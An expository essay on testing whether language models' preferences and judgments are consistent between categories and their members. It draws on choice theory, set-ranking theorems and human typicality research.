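# Whether language models' preferences and judgments stay consistent when one category contains another

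## Nested categories and how a language model is asked about them

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Companies further train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions. People ask these models what is true of a category and which of two categories is better. Some categories contain others, as animals include birds and birds include robins. A researcher can therefore ask a model the same question about birds, robins and penguins, and check whether the answers are consistent.

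It is not always obvious whether a language model's preferences about categories are consistent with its preferences about their members. Suppose a model says it would rather save birds than mammals. Someone then gives it a hundred pairs of one bird and one mammal, such as a robin and an otter or a penguin and an elephant, and it chooses to save the mammal in seventy of them. These results are not necessarily inconsistent, because the first question didn't specify how many birds were at stake or which ones, and nobody told the model that its answer about the groups had to be a tally of its answers about the members. Showing an inconsistency would require knowing what "birds" covered and how much can be inferred from the answers.

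### What a category covers

The extension of a word is the set of things it covers. The extension of "bird" includes every bird, regardless of typicality (how good an example people find it), so it includes penguins even though people find robins better examples. Category inclusion means that the extension of one category lies entirely within the extension of another, as that of "robin" lies within that of "bird".

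A taxonomy is made up of chains of inclusion, and psychologists distinguish three levels in it. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called furniture a superordinate category, chair a basic one and kitchen chair a subordinate one. They singled out the basic level because of what category membership lets you predict. Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common, so you can predict little about a thing from knowing that it is furniture. Kitchen chairs have many attributes in common, but they share most of them with all other chairs. Rosch and colleagues expressed this as cue validity, which is the probability that a thing belongs to the category given a certain attribute, summed over the category's attributes. (The sum is not a probability. If it were, the widest category would always have the highest value, since every chair is also furniture.)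 In their experiments, the basic categories were the widest ones whose members have similar shapes and call for similar movements, and the ones children name earliest.

The category level people use most readily depends on how much they know about the subject. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, used subordinate names as often as basic ones and sorted things just as fast at the subordinate level. The level of "bird" is also unclear. Rosch and colleagues classed it as a superordinate, above eagle and sparrow, before they had collected any data, yet many people who see a sparrow simply call it a "bird". When questioning a language model, it is therefore safer to compare birds with mammals than with dogs, because a difference in level could be mistaken for a difference in preference.

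Everyday categories also have unclear boundaries. *Natural categories* (1978) reports a study in which thirty college students judged, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their answers about such items between sessions. Anyone testing a model's answers about furniture should therefore leave out bookends, because a mismatch there may only mean that the model did not count them as furniture.

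Biology has more precisely defined categories. Modern biologists classify organisms by clades, each made up of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Birds and mammals are both clades. Reptiles in the ordinary sense (lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles) are not, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so any clade that includes all reptiles also includes birds. Fish are even further from being a clade, since the smallest clade containing sharks, salmon and lungfish also contains frogs, robins and people.

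The wording of a test question can affect whether its categories are nested. "Reptiles or birds?" compares two separate groups in everyday usage, but it compares a group with part of itself if "reptiles" means the clade, which includes birds. Both senses appear in a model's training text, and the rules for a consistent answer depend on which one applies. Less technical words can be ambiguous too. Rosch and colleagues decided against using "animal" as a superordinate because English speakers commonly use it to mean "mammal".

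### Four ways to get an answer

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply with only the letter. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used the models' choices to fit a number to each outcome, so that the outcome with the higher number tended to be chosen. Forced choice is the natural format for the bird-and-mammal pairs, but it makes the model choose even when it prefers neither option.

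A rating takes one item at a time and asks for a number on a scale. The largest exercise of this sort is that of Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, who collected 74.9 million ratings of single words from ten models, on fourteen scales such as morality, concreteness and how exciting or calming a word is. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

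The "word" term is the part of a rating that all the models share, and the "model" term is one model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. The combined term is that model's response to that word in particular, and it accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. This split is useful for nested categories because, when one model rates both "bird" and "robin", its general tendency cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, as long as neither rating is limited by the end of the scale.

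Researchers can get prices from a model by asking it directly, by having it vote yes or no at a series of different costs, or by having it choose among goods with price tags. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used the last method in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, price and other features, estimated the weight of each feature, and converted the weights into money. The method worked for the larger models. Several smaller ones chose the first room regardless of its features, or appeared to prefer higher prices.

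Different methods can give different answers even for the same model. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey about cleaner rivers and asked each to advise a household on whether to vote for a tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, including at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. When they asked the same model for the most that a household with a higher income should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. A model's "price for saving birds" therefore depends on the method used to measure it, and a comparison between a group and its members has to use the same method for both.

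The last approach is to read the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it a question. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and a researcher with access to the model's output can compare them. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such readings with the same models' answers to questions like "What word is most likely to come next?". The two differed, and the direct readings usually did as well or better on tests of grammar and plausibility.

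Those were small or early models, and companies that sell access to their models have often blocked users from reading word probabilities this way. These probabilities are also easy to misinterpret, because the probability of the word "bird" after some phrase is how likely the word is to come next. That is different from the model's estimate, when asked, of how likely a statement about birds is to be true.

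### Order, wording and repetition

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference. If a model answers "A" when option A is the robin, it may have done so because it prefers the robin or because the robin is listed first. Telling these apart requires swapping the two options and asking again.

The order in which two options are listed can strongly affect which one a model picks. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of first names, in both orders and under fifty wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82% of the time, and the other four models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. With invented city names, GPT-5 Mini picked the first only 39% of the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between two passages of text,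 the share of first-listed picks ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. According to the review of earlier work in *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, the size of the effect is well established but its direction is still in dispute.

Researchers usually deal with this by asking in both orders and averaging the results, which they call counterbalancing. But averaging can't distinguish a model that always answers A from one that has no preference, because both choose the robin in half the trials. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare the model that always answers A to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If the options are swapped on half the exam papers, the student looks perfectly balanced.

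Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's choice of the same letter in both orders as indifference between the options. GPT-4o, offered $3,000 or a car, answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000, as we would expect if it were indifferent at around $3,000. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also supports this interpretation, because position mattered mostly when the two options were close in value.

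A result from Won and colleagues fits less well. They put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.8 through the command-line program that subscribers use, and it gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of them. The figure was 39% through the raw programming interface and 22% with the model's reasoning switched on. A truly indifferent model would show up as "locked" on about a third of the items by chance. The choices also became much more one-sided without the subscribers' program. If the model had simply been indifferent, changing the program should not have revealed a preference. The same letter twice is therefore not enough to establish indifference, although the new setting may have created the preference, and Won and colleagues do not call the later reading the true one. It seems safer to treat such a pair as unanswered, or to improve one option and see whether the answer changes, as Mazeika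 and colleagues did with the car.

The format can also hide neutrality by forcing a choice. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. In the opening example, the model may have chosen some of the seventy mammals only because it had no way to decline.

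Wording also affects the answers. When Blumer and colleagues asked which of two names a model would "put first", it mostly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. With numbers, the same wording gave almost perfectly consistent answers, and only 0.2% of the choices went against the best single ranking. When the question was which number the model "personally fancied", about a third did. The most consistent answers therefore came from a question that the model had apparently taken as a request to sort. Consistency is good evidence that the model followed some rule, but the rule need not be a preference.

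Mazeika and colleagues found that rewording had much less effect. GPT-4o's values for their outcomes stayed much the same across different phrasings and seven languages. The most likely reason for the difference is the options being compared. Changing a verb will not alter a model's choice between saving a child from a terminal illness and keeping a company's software from deletion, but it may alter a choice between two baby names. Choosing between a robin and a sparrow is probably more like choosing between baby names, so it may also depend on the wording.

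Researchers repeat each question because a model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answer can change from one run to the next. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, as did Alexander and Kling. When the true split is even, the proportion from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.15, so choosing the bird six times out of ten doesn't show a preference. Won and colleagues asked forty times, which halves the error.

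### Judgments and preferences

A judgment is an answer about what is true or likely, so a model that says penguins fly is wrong regardless of its other answers. A preference is an answer about what is better or worth more, and no fact can show it to be wrong. Blumer and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with questions people actually ask chatbots about when Netflix was founded and what to name a child. Researchers can test only whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, and Alexander and Kling say explicitly that passing such a test shows the model is coherent but doesn't show that its answers are correct.

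When two judgments contradict each other, at least one is false and someone can check which, but nothing outside the model determines which of two conflicting preferences should change. So in the opening case, neither the answer "birds" nor any of the seventy mammal answers is a mistake on its own.

A question such as "What is a parrot worth?" calls for a judgment if it means the price in a shop, and for a preference if it means what the model would give up to have one. Advice falls somewhere between the two. Alexander and Kling cast the model as a household's adviser because a person who would pay less for strictly more may just have muddled tastes, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made an error that harms someone else.

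Nearly all the preferences researchers have collected in these ways are stated preferences, meaning a model's answers when asked what it would choose, prefer or pay. Its choices in a concrete situation may differ, and how much depends on the method. For Llama 3.1 405B, Mahajan and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.2 between the values the model endorsed in the abstract and the values its choices in detailed dilemmas favoured. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions.

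The word "preference" here refers to a pattern of answers in which the model picks the bird over the mammal in either order, under several wordings, and on most repetitions. It doesn't imply feelings, because a model could produce that pattern whether or not it felt anything about birds.

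## What agreement between a group and its members requires

For judgments, agreement is a matter of logic. Every ostrich is a bird, so if all birds have a certain enzyme, all ostriches have it, and a model that accepts the claim about birds but denies the one about ostriches contradicts itself. The inference doesn't work in reverse, since robins may lack an enzyme that every ostrich has. It also depends on the word "all". "Birds fly" is a generic, a statement about a kind with no quantifier such as "all" or "most", and people accept it while knowing that penguins don't fly. "Most birds fly" doesn't imply that penguins fly either, because the exceptions can all belong to one subgroup. A question therefore has to include "all" to test for a firm contradiction.

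The other firm rule is that a subset is never more probable than the set containing it. If something lands on a bird table, it can't be more likely to be a robin than to be a songbird, because every robin is a songbird. In numbers,

P(songbird) = P(robin) + P(songbird other than a robin)

and the last term is never negative. (The conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, breaks this rule.)

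The rule holds even for a model that gives only "more likely" or "less likely" as answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists conditions that such comparisons must meet for probabilities to represent them. One is that no event is less likely than an impossible one. Another is that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison doesn't change it, provided the event overlaps neither side. By the first condition, an impossible event is no more likely than a songbird other than a robin. Adding "a robin" to both sides gives "a robin is no more likely than a songbird".

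Widening a group makes it more probable that something belongs to the group, but less probable that every member has a given property. For example, "all birds have the enzyme" can't be more probable than "all ostriches have the enzyme", because the ostrich claim is true whenever the bird claim is.

### Five things "birds" can stand for

Preferences have no such general rule, because what counts as consistent depends on what "birds" stands for. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of economics research on this problem, considers how someone who prefers one object to another, say a robin to a gull, would rank each alone and the two together. It finds that six different rankings are defensible. For example, if chance decides which bird you get, the pair ranks between the robin and the gull. If you can pick, the pair is as good as the robin. If you get both,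 the pair is better than either bird alone when you like both, and worse than either when you want neither. Endriss (2011), in lecture slides with the same title as the survey, asks what a ranking of objects tells us about how to rank sets of them, and answers "in general, nothing".

Five readings cover most of what a person or a model might mean by preferring birds to mammals.

| What "birds" stands for | Rule for a consistent answer |
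|---|---|
| Every bird | Dominance: if you prefer every member of A to every member of B, you prefer A to B |
| One bird, nobody says which | Averaging condition: the group's value lies between the values of its parts |
| The typical bird | No rule links the group to its other members |
| All the birds together | Monotonicity: a bundle of goods is worth at least as much as any part of it |
| Whichever bird you pick | Contraction consistency: what you choose from a large set, you also choose from any smaller set containing it |

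On the first reading, "I prefer birds to mammals" means that you prefer every bird to every mammal, so choosing one otter over one robin refutes it. Few people mean anything that strong. Dominance is the reverse inference, that if you prefer every bird to every mammal, you should prefer birds to mammals. This is hard to dispute when only one animal from each group is at stake, because you would prefer the bird to any possible mammal whether the bird was picked at random, for being typical, or by you.

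Dominance can fail for bundles. Suppose a conservationist would rather save any single kakapo than any single takahe (both are rare birds from New Zealand). Given a choice between saving two male kakapos and saving a breeding pair of takahes, the same person may well choose the takahes, because only they can produce chicks. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that the value of one item depends on which others come with it. Dominance can also fail without complementarity when the numbers differ, since three takahes may be worth more than one kakapo. It therefore makes sense to apply dominance only to choices between one animal from each group.

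### One unspecified bird

A charity might offer to rescue "a bird" without saying which. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics, fits this case. "The charity rescues a bird" can come true in several ways, and Jeffrey's formula gives it the average value of those ways, weighting each by its probability given that the charity rescues a bird. If every bird is either a songbird or a seabird,

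value(a bird) = P(songbird | bird) × value(songbird) + P(seabird | bird) × value(seabird)

Suppose a songbird is worth 6 to the model and a seabird 4, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Then "a bird" is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

The averaging condition is the part a tester can check without knowing the weights. Whatever they are, the value of "a bird" must lie between 4 and 6, so a stated value of 7 breaks the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the condition on the grounds that a claim can hardly be better, or worse, than every way in which it could come true. If the two parts differ in value and both are possible, the group's value should fall strictly between theirs. A stated value of exactly 4 or 6 is a less serious failure, because it may follow a different rule for valuing groups. Barberà and colleagues describe a pessimist who ranks a set by its worst member,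 which would give 4, and an optimist who ranks it by its best, which would give 6.

One objection is that the weights change with the question. In a question about an oil spill, "a bird" is probably a seabird. Reversing the weights lowers the bird's value to 4.6, so if a mammal is worth 5, the model switches from preferring the bird to preferring the mammal, even though its value for each kind of animal is the same. Jeffrey's theory allows for this because its weights are probabilities conditional on the option in question, but a tester can't estimate the weights from one question and use them in another. The range from 4 to 6 still applies if the values of the songbird and the seabird stay the same in the new setting. Those values may change too, since rescuing an oiled gull may matter more than rescuing a healthy one.

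A deeper objection is that the value of what happens can depend on what might have happened. Suppose a raffle gives you a one in ten chance of a songbird, worth 6 to you, and otherwise a seabird. Disappointment at missing the songbird makes the seabird worth 3 to you instead of 4. The raffle is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, which is less than either bird on its own. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* extends Jeffrey's theory to include such preferences. The averaging works again once "a seabird" and "a seabird after missing a songbird" count as different outcomes. Such disappointment is unlikely to matter much when a charity does the rescuing, but it could matter in a test that offers prizes.

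### The typical bird

The word "bird" may bring a robin to mind, and the answer may then be about robins. Suppose a robin is worth 6.5, a little more than songbirds in general. If the robin stands in for all birds, birds are worth 6.5 too. That is more than either songbirds or seabirds, so the averaging condition fails again, even though each step looks reasonable.

On this reading, the other birds don't affect the answer. Birds would still be worth 6.5 if penguins became worthless or gulls became twice as common. Ignoring the other members is sometimes reasonable. Someone who says they prefer dogs to cats has probably not considered every breed, and we wouldn't call them incoherent for that. The typical member's value is also an easy way to estimate the average when the two are similar, but checking that they are similar requires the values of the other members, which the shortcut was meant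 to avoid. If the question is explicitly about a bird drawn at random, 6.5 is the wrong answer for a model with these values.

### All the birds together

If the model would be saving the whole group, a value of 7 is now consistent. The songbird alone is worth 6 and the seabird adds something, so one songbird and one seabird together can be worth 7. A value of 5.4 would now be inconsistent, because it makes the two birds worth less than the songbird alone. Scope tests apply this rule by checking that people or models value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller good it contains.

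Monotonicity doesn't require the values to add up to 10. A rescuer may think the second bird matters less than the first. Barberà and colleagues give a ranking of three items and all their combinations that departs further from addition. If the items are birds, the penguin ranks first on its own, followed by the gull and then the robin. Among the pairs, robin and gull rank first, then robin and penguin, then gull and penguin. Every pair ranks above every single bird, and all three together rank above every pair. Each extra bird is an improvement, so the ranking satisfies monotonicity. But adding up values for the individual birds could never produce this ranking, because the gull is better than the penguin alongside a robin and worse on its own.

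A taste for diversity can have this effect. Someone who already has a songbird may want a seabird next, even though they value a single songbird more than a single seabird. The value of a collection is then not the sum of the values of its birds, but this doesn't count against monotonicity, because adding a bird never makes a collection less varied.

Two other objections are more serious. The rule only covers goods, and for someone who dislikes wasps, a larger bundle of wasps is worse. Good things can also spoil each other. Someone may like both cats and canaries but not want them in the same cage. The usual reply is that a larger bundle can't leave you worse off if you are free to refuse part of it. If the question doesn't allow refusal, a tester needs to check that the model values the extra items alongside the rest, not just separately.

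### Whichever bird you pick

The last reading treats the group as a menu. If you care only about the bird you end up with, the menu is worth as much as its best option. In the example, birds are worth at least 6.5 because the robin is on the menu, and they are worth 7 if the best bird is worth 7.

Contraction consistency applies to the choices themselves. A model that picks the puffin from all birds should also pick it from the seabirds, since the puffin is still available and only some of the other options have been removed. This condition matters because choices fit a preference relation between pairs of options exactly when they satisfy it and a companion condition for growing sets, under which an option that wins in each of two sets also wins in the two combined. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites this result, which is by the economist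 Amartya Sen.

Because a model's answers vary between runs, the condition has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Dasgupta's *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence* gives a general version, which includes an older condition called regularity: removing some options never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. If a model picks the puffin in 40% of runs when choosing among all birds, it should pick the puffin in at least 40% of runs when choosing among seabirds.

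Sen later criticized such rules. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an option the guest doesn't take changes the choice between an apple and nothing. This violates contraction consistency, but most people would find the guest's behaviour easy to understand. The options on a menu can also convey information. A list of birds that includes the kakapo may suggest that the question is about endangered species, and a model could reasonably change its answer for that reason, even if it doesn't pick the kakapo.

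The standard reply is to describe the options more fully. "The last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never reversed a preference. But a detailed enough description can make any pair of choices look consistent. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. A tester can reduce this problem by deciding which features define an option before seeing the answers.

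People may also value having a choice, apart from what they end up choosing. Barberà and colleagues mention diners who prefer a longer menu because the kitchen may have run out of their favourite dish. To them, a menu can be worth more than its best dish, so valuing a group of birds above the best bird in it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Winning on average and losing most pairs

In the opening case, a model said it would rather save birds than mammals and then chose the mammal in seventy of a hundred pairs. The averaging condition allows this. Take ten birds and ten mammals, and suppose each mammal is worth 5, three of the birds are worth 10 each, and the other seven are worth 4 each. The average bird is worth

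(3 × 10 + 7 × 4) / 10 = 5.8

so if all ten are equally likely, "a bird" is worth more than "a mammal". There are a hundred ways to pair one of the birds with one of the mammals, and the mammal wins in seventy of them.

This happens because a forced choice records which animal won but not by how much. Here the birds win by a margin of 5 and lose by a margin of 1. More lopsided values can make them lose even more pairs. With one bird worth 100 and nine worth 4 each, the birds average 13.6 but lose ninety of the hundred pairs. They can't lose all hundred, because dominance would then require the model to prefer mammals.

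The same answers can be consistent on other readings. The model could value all birds together more than all mammals together, since there are more species of bird. It could also prefer the best bird to the best mammal, or the typical bird to the typical mammal. The seventy choices are a contradiction only if the model prefers every bird to every mammal.

A ranking is not enough to show an inconsistency on the averaging reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two pairs of prospects, one scoring 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the scores only express a ranking, the 5 could be a 10 without changing the order, and the second pair would then have the higher average.

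A tester can find the missing distances by offering choices that involve chance. Suppose the model can have a gull for certain, or a lottery that yields a robin with some probability and otherwise a penguin. If it is indifferent when the robin's probability is 3/4, the gull's value is three quarters of the way from the penguin's to the robin's, assuming the model values a lottery at the average of its prizes. With such numbers and a set of weights, the tester could calculate what "a bird" should be worth and compare that with the model's answer.

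### Splitting a category

Dividing a category into named parts can change how often a model chooses it. In the classic example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. Nothing that matters to the commuter has changed, so the probability of driving should still be one half.

A formula from the psychologist Duncan Luce gives a different answer. Each option has a positive score v, and its probability is its share of the total:

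P(option i) = vᵢ / (sum of the scores of all the options)

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, considers a car and a bus that take equally long and so have equal scores. The car's probability is 1/2 when the options are the car and one bus, and 1/3 when they are the car, a red bus and a blue bus. The formula follows from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the objection to the economist Gerard Debreu and gives a version with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. When all three are available, people who are evenly split between the pony and either bicycle should choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. Luce's formula can't produce those shares because it ignores how similar the bicycles are.

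A language model might choose "a bird" and "a mammal" equally often, then choose "a songbird", "a seabird" and "a mammal" a third of the time each. That would suggest it was spreading its answers evenly over the labels. This wouldn't violate regularity, which allows the mammal's share to fall when the list gets longer. But if "a bird" meant whichever bird the model preferred, splitting the category would add nothing new to choose from, so the shares of songbirds and seabirds should add up to the old share of birds.

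If "a bird" means an unspecified bird, splitting the category gives the model a new option. Suppose a mammal is worth 5.5, "a bird" 5.4 and a songbird 6. The model should choose the mammal over "a bird", but the songbird once the list separates songbirds from seabirds. This switch is consistent because the finer list lets the model avoid the seabirds. Comparing a coarse list with a fine one therefore makes sense only if it is clear from the question who picks the bird.

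### Kannai and Peleg's theorem

A demanding tester might want a model's preferences between groups to satisfy every reasonable rule at once. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that this can be impossible. Their theorem concerns groups read as "one of these, with no probabilities given", and Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, set out its two rules:

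- The Gärdenfors principle: adding an object that is better than everything in a group makes the group strictly better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the group strictly worse.
- Independence: if group A is strictly better than group B, and someone adds to both an object that was in neither, A with the addition is still at least as good as B with the addition.

The theorem states that if someone ranks six or more objects from best to worst without ties, no ranking of all the nonempty groups of those objects satisfies both rules. The ranking of groups may contain ties, but it must be complete (it compares every two groups) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). With five or fewer objects, such rankings exist.

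The first step of the proof shows that the two rules make every group exactly as good as the pair formed by its best and worst members. By the Gärdenfors principle, removing the best member from a group of three or more leaves a group that is better than its worst member alone. If the best member is then added to both the remaining group and the worst member, independence implies that the whole group is at least as good as the pair. The mirror-image argument, which removes the worst member first, shows that the pair is at least as good as the group.

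Now number six birds from 1, the best, to 6, the worst, and compare bird 3 alone with the group {2, 5}.

1. Suppose bird 3 is strictly better. Adding bird 6 to both sides makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Since only the best and worst members count, {3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second group is the first plus a better bird, so the Gärdenfors principle makes it strictly better, which is a contradiction.
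2. So {2, 5} is at least as good as bird 3, and therefore strictly better than bird 4. Adding bird 1 to both sides makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in the middle again, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first group is the second plus a worse bird, so it should be strictly worse. Both possibilities have failed.

No model can satisfy both rules across all 63 groups that six birds can form, so a tester has to drop one, and which one depends on how the groups are read. Barberà and colleagues report an observation by Peter Fishburn that the Gärdenfors principle tends to exclude rankings by total value, while independence tends to exclude rankings by average value. Adding a bird worth 4 raises a group's total even if that bird is the worst in the group. Averages can break independence because a group of birds worth 4, 6 and 8 averages 6 and beats a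 single bird worth 5, but adding a bird worth 10 to each makes the averages 7 and 7.5, which reverses the order. This reversal is not irrational, because the added bird has a one in four chance of being the one you get from the first group and a one in two chance from the second. A model that follows the averaging condition with positive weights should therefore break independence somewhere, and a tester shouldn't count that against it.

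Slightly stronger requirements lead to a contradiction with fewer birds. If adding the same bird to both groups must keep a strict preference strict, three birds are enough, even when the model may leave some groups unranked. It is also hard to see in advance which rules conflict. Geist and Endriss used a computer to search about a million combinations of twenty published principles, for up to eight objects, and found 84 impossibility theorems. One of them shows a conflict among principles that three specialists had claimed in print were compatible.

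The theorem depends on ranking every possible group. Maly's *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) shows that the two rules become compatible if we leave out just the group containing only the two lowest-ranked objects.

The conflict disappears in a strict taxonomy, where any two categories are either nested or entirely separate. To apply independence to songbirds and seabirds, a tester would need the categories "songbirds and the ostrich" and "seabirds and the ostrich". These overlap without either containing the other, so no strict taxonomy includes both. The same problem arises for any other two categories, which leaves independence with no cases to apply to. A model that averages can therefore satisfy both rules across birds, songbirds and robins. The theorem becomes relevant again when a tester includes categories that partly overlap, such as birds, pets and predators, or makes up groups by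 listing animals.

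## Typicality in people and in language models

If a model answers a question about birds as though it were about the typical bird, its answer depends on which bird is typical. Psychologists have measured typicality in people since the 1970s, mostly by asking for ratings. Researchers have tried to measure it in language models in several ways, and the models' agreement with people ranges from almost none to fairly strong, depending largely on the method.

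### Ratings and family resemblance

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) had 209 English speakers rate 565 items from ten categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, on a scale from 1 (a very good example of the category) to 7 (a very poor one). They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases.

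These ratings are judgments, not preferences. When Rosch and Mervis (1975) had students rate pictures in the same way for *Family Resemblances*, they explained that a retriever is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese, and that someone can know this and still prefer to own the Pekinese. Similarly, a model could rate the robin as the most typical bird and choose to save the penguin without being inconsistent.

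Rosch and Mervis also wanted to know what makes some members more typical than others. They took twenty items from each of six categories and had 400 students list the attributes of a few items each, with ninety seconds per item. Each attribute scored a point for every item in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the total for its attributes:

family resemblance = sum, over the item's attributes, of the number of members with that attribute

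An item scores highly if many other members of its category share its attributes. The researchers compared these scores with typicality ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Two of the six categories had no attribute that all twenty items shared, and the other four had only one each, such as "you eat it" for fruit. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, compared with two for the five least typical. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people feel sure all vehicles have a lot in common because the word brings the most typical ones to mind.

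Studies of real categories can show only that typicality and family resemblance go together, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter appears in all six strings, but M and Q each appear in five. A string's score is the sum of the number of strings in which each of its letters appears, so PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21 and JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Students learned to tell such a category from another that shared no letters with it. They then classified the two highest-scoring strings in an average of 560 milliseconds and the two lowest-scoring in 692, and they ranked the high scorers as more typical. When all six strings had the same score, there were no reliable differences.

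In a further experiment, strings that shared letters with the other category were less typical and took longer to classify. A typical member therefore resembles other members of its own category but not members of other categories. With real categories, people similarly confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a penguin is one. They are also more willing to extend a new fact to all birds when it is about robins than about penguins.

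### Prototypes and exemplars

There are two main accounts of how people store a category. On the prototype account, people keep a summary, such as an average bird, and judge an animal by how close it is to that. On the exemplar account, they remember individual birds and compare the animal with those. Both accounts predict that people will judge robins to be typical, because a robin is close to the average bird and also resembles many of the birds people have seen.

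The family resemblance score fits either account, because it can be read as a match with the category's overall letter counts, which would be a prototype, or as the total overlap with its individual members. PHMQB shares 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 2 letters with the six strings in its category (the 5 is its overlap with itself), and these also add up to 21. Rosch and Mervis said they were describing how categories are structured, not proposing a model of how people process them.

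The accounts differ more clearly for clusters of unusual members. Suppose a zookeeper who knows several kinds of penguin sees a new one. It is unlike the average bird but similar to several birds the keeper remembers, so the exemplar account predicts quick recognition, while the account based on a single average bird does not. When someone is asked about "birds" repeatedly, a stored summary should also give much the same answer each time, but an answer based on remembered birds could change with the birds that come to mind.

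### Typicality, frequency and membership

How typical an item seems depends partly on how often people see it, but more on its features, so seeing many robins doesn't fully explain why people find them typical birds. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that someone can see rugs and tables every day and still find the table a much better example of furniture.

Word frequency has more influence when people list members of a category than when they rate how typical those members are. The items people list most often tend to be the ones they rate as typical, but common words also have some advantage in listing that they don't seem to have in ratings. This matters for research on models because some studies compare a model with human ratings and others with human lists.

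Typicality also differs from degree of membership, since a penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. The rating scale can hide this difference, because Rosch and Mervis told people to give a 7 both to pictures that fitted the category very poorly and to pictures of non-members. The two are related at the edges of a category, though. In *Natural categories*, the items whose membership students disagreed about, such as bookends in the furniture category, were of intermediate typicality. A tester who needs to know whether a model counts something as furniture should therefore ask it directly rather than infer this from a typicality rating.

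Typicality also depends on point of view. American students gave different typicality ratings for the same categories when asked to take the perspective of, for example, a French person or a businessperson. A model may also have no single typical bird if its answers change with the role a user gives it.

### Car seats, chairs and furniture

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found that many people agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but not that car seats are furniture. If categories were strict sets, the first two claims would imply the third. Twenty students judged whether various objects were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves or cases, and whether the same objects were furniture. All twenty counted chairs as furniture, but ten said that a car seat was a chair and not furniture, while eight said it was both.

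Among students who counted the narrower category as furniture, 22% of the judgments followed this pattern. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight broad categories, the figure was 21%. For example, 17 students classed birds as pets, and all 17 said a vulture was a bird but not a pet. These percentages don't show how common the pattern is in everyday categories, because Hampton chose the objects to produce it and was aiming for about a quarter.

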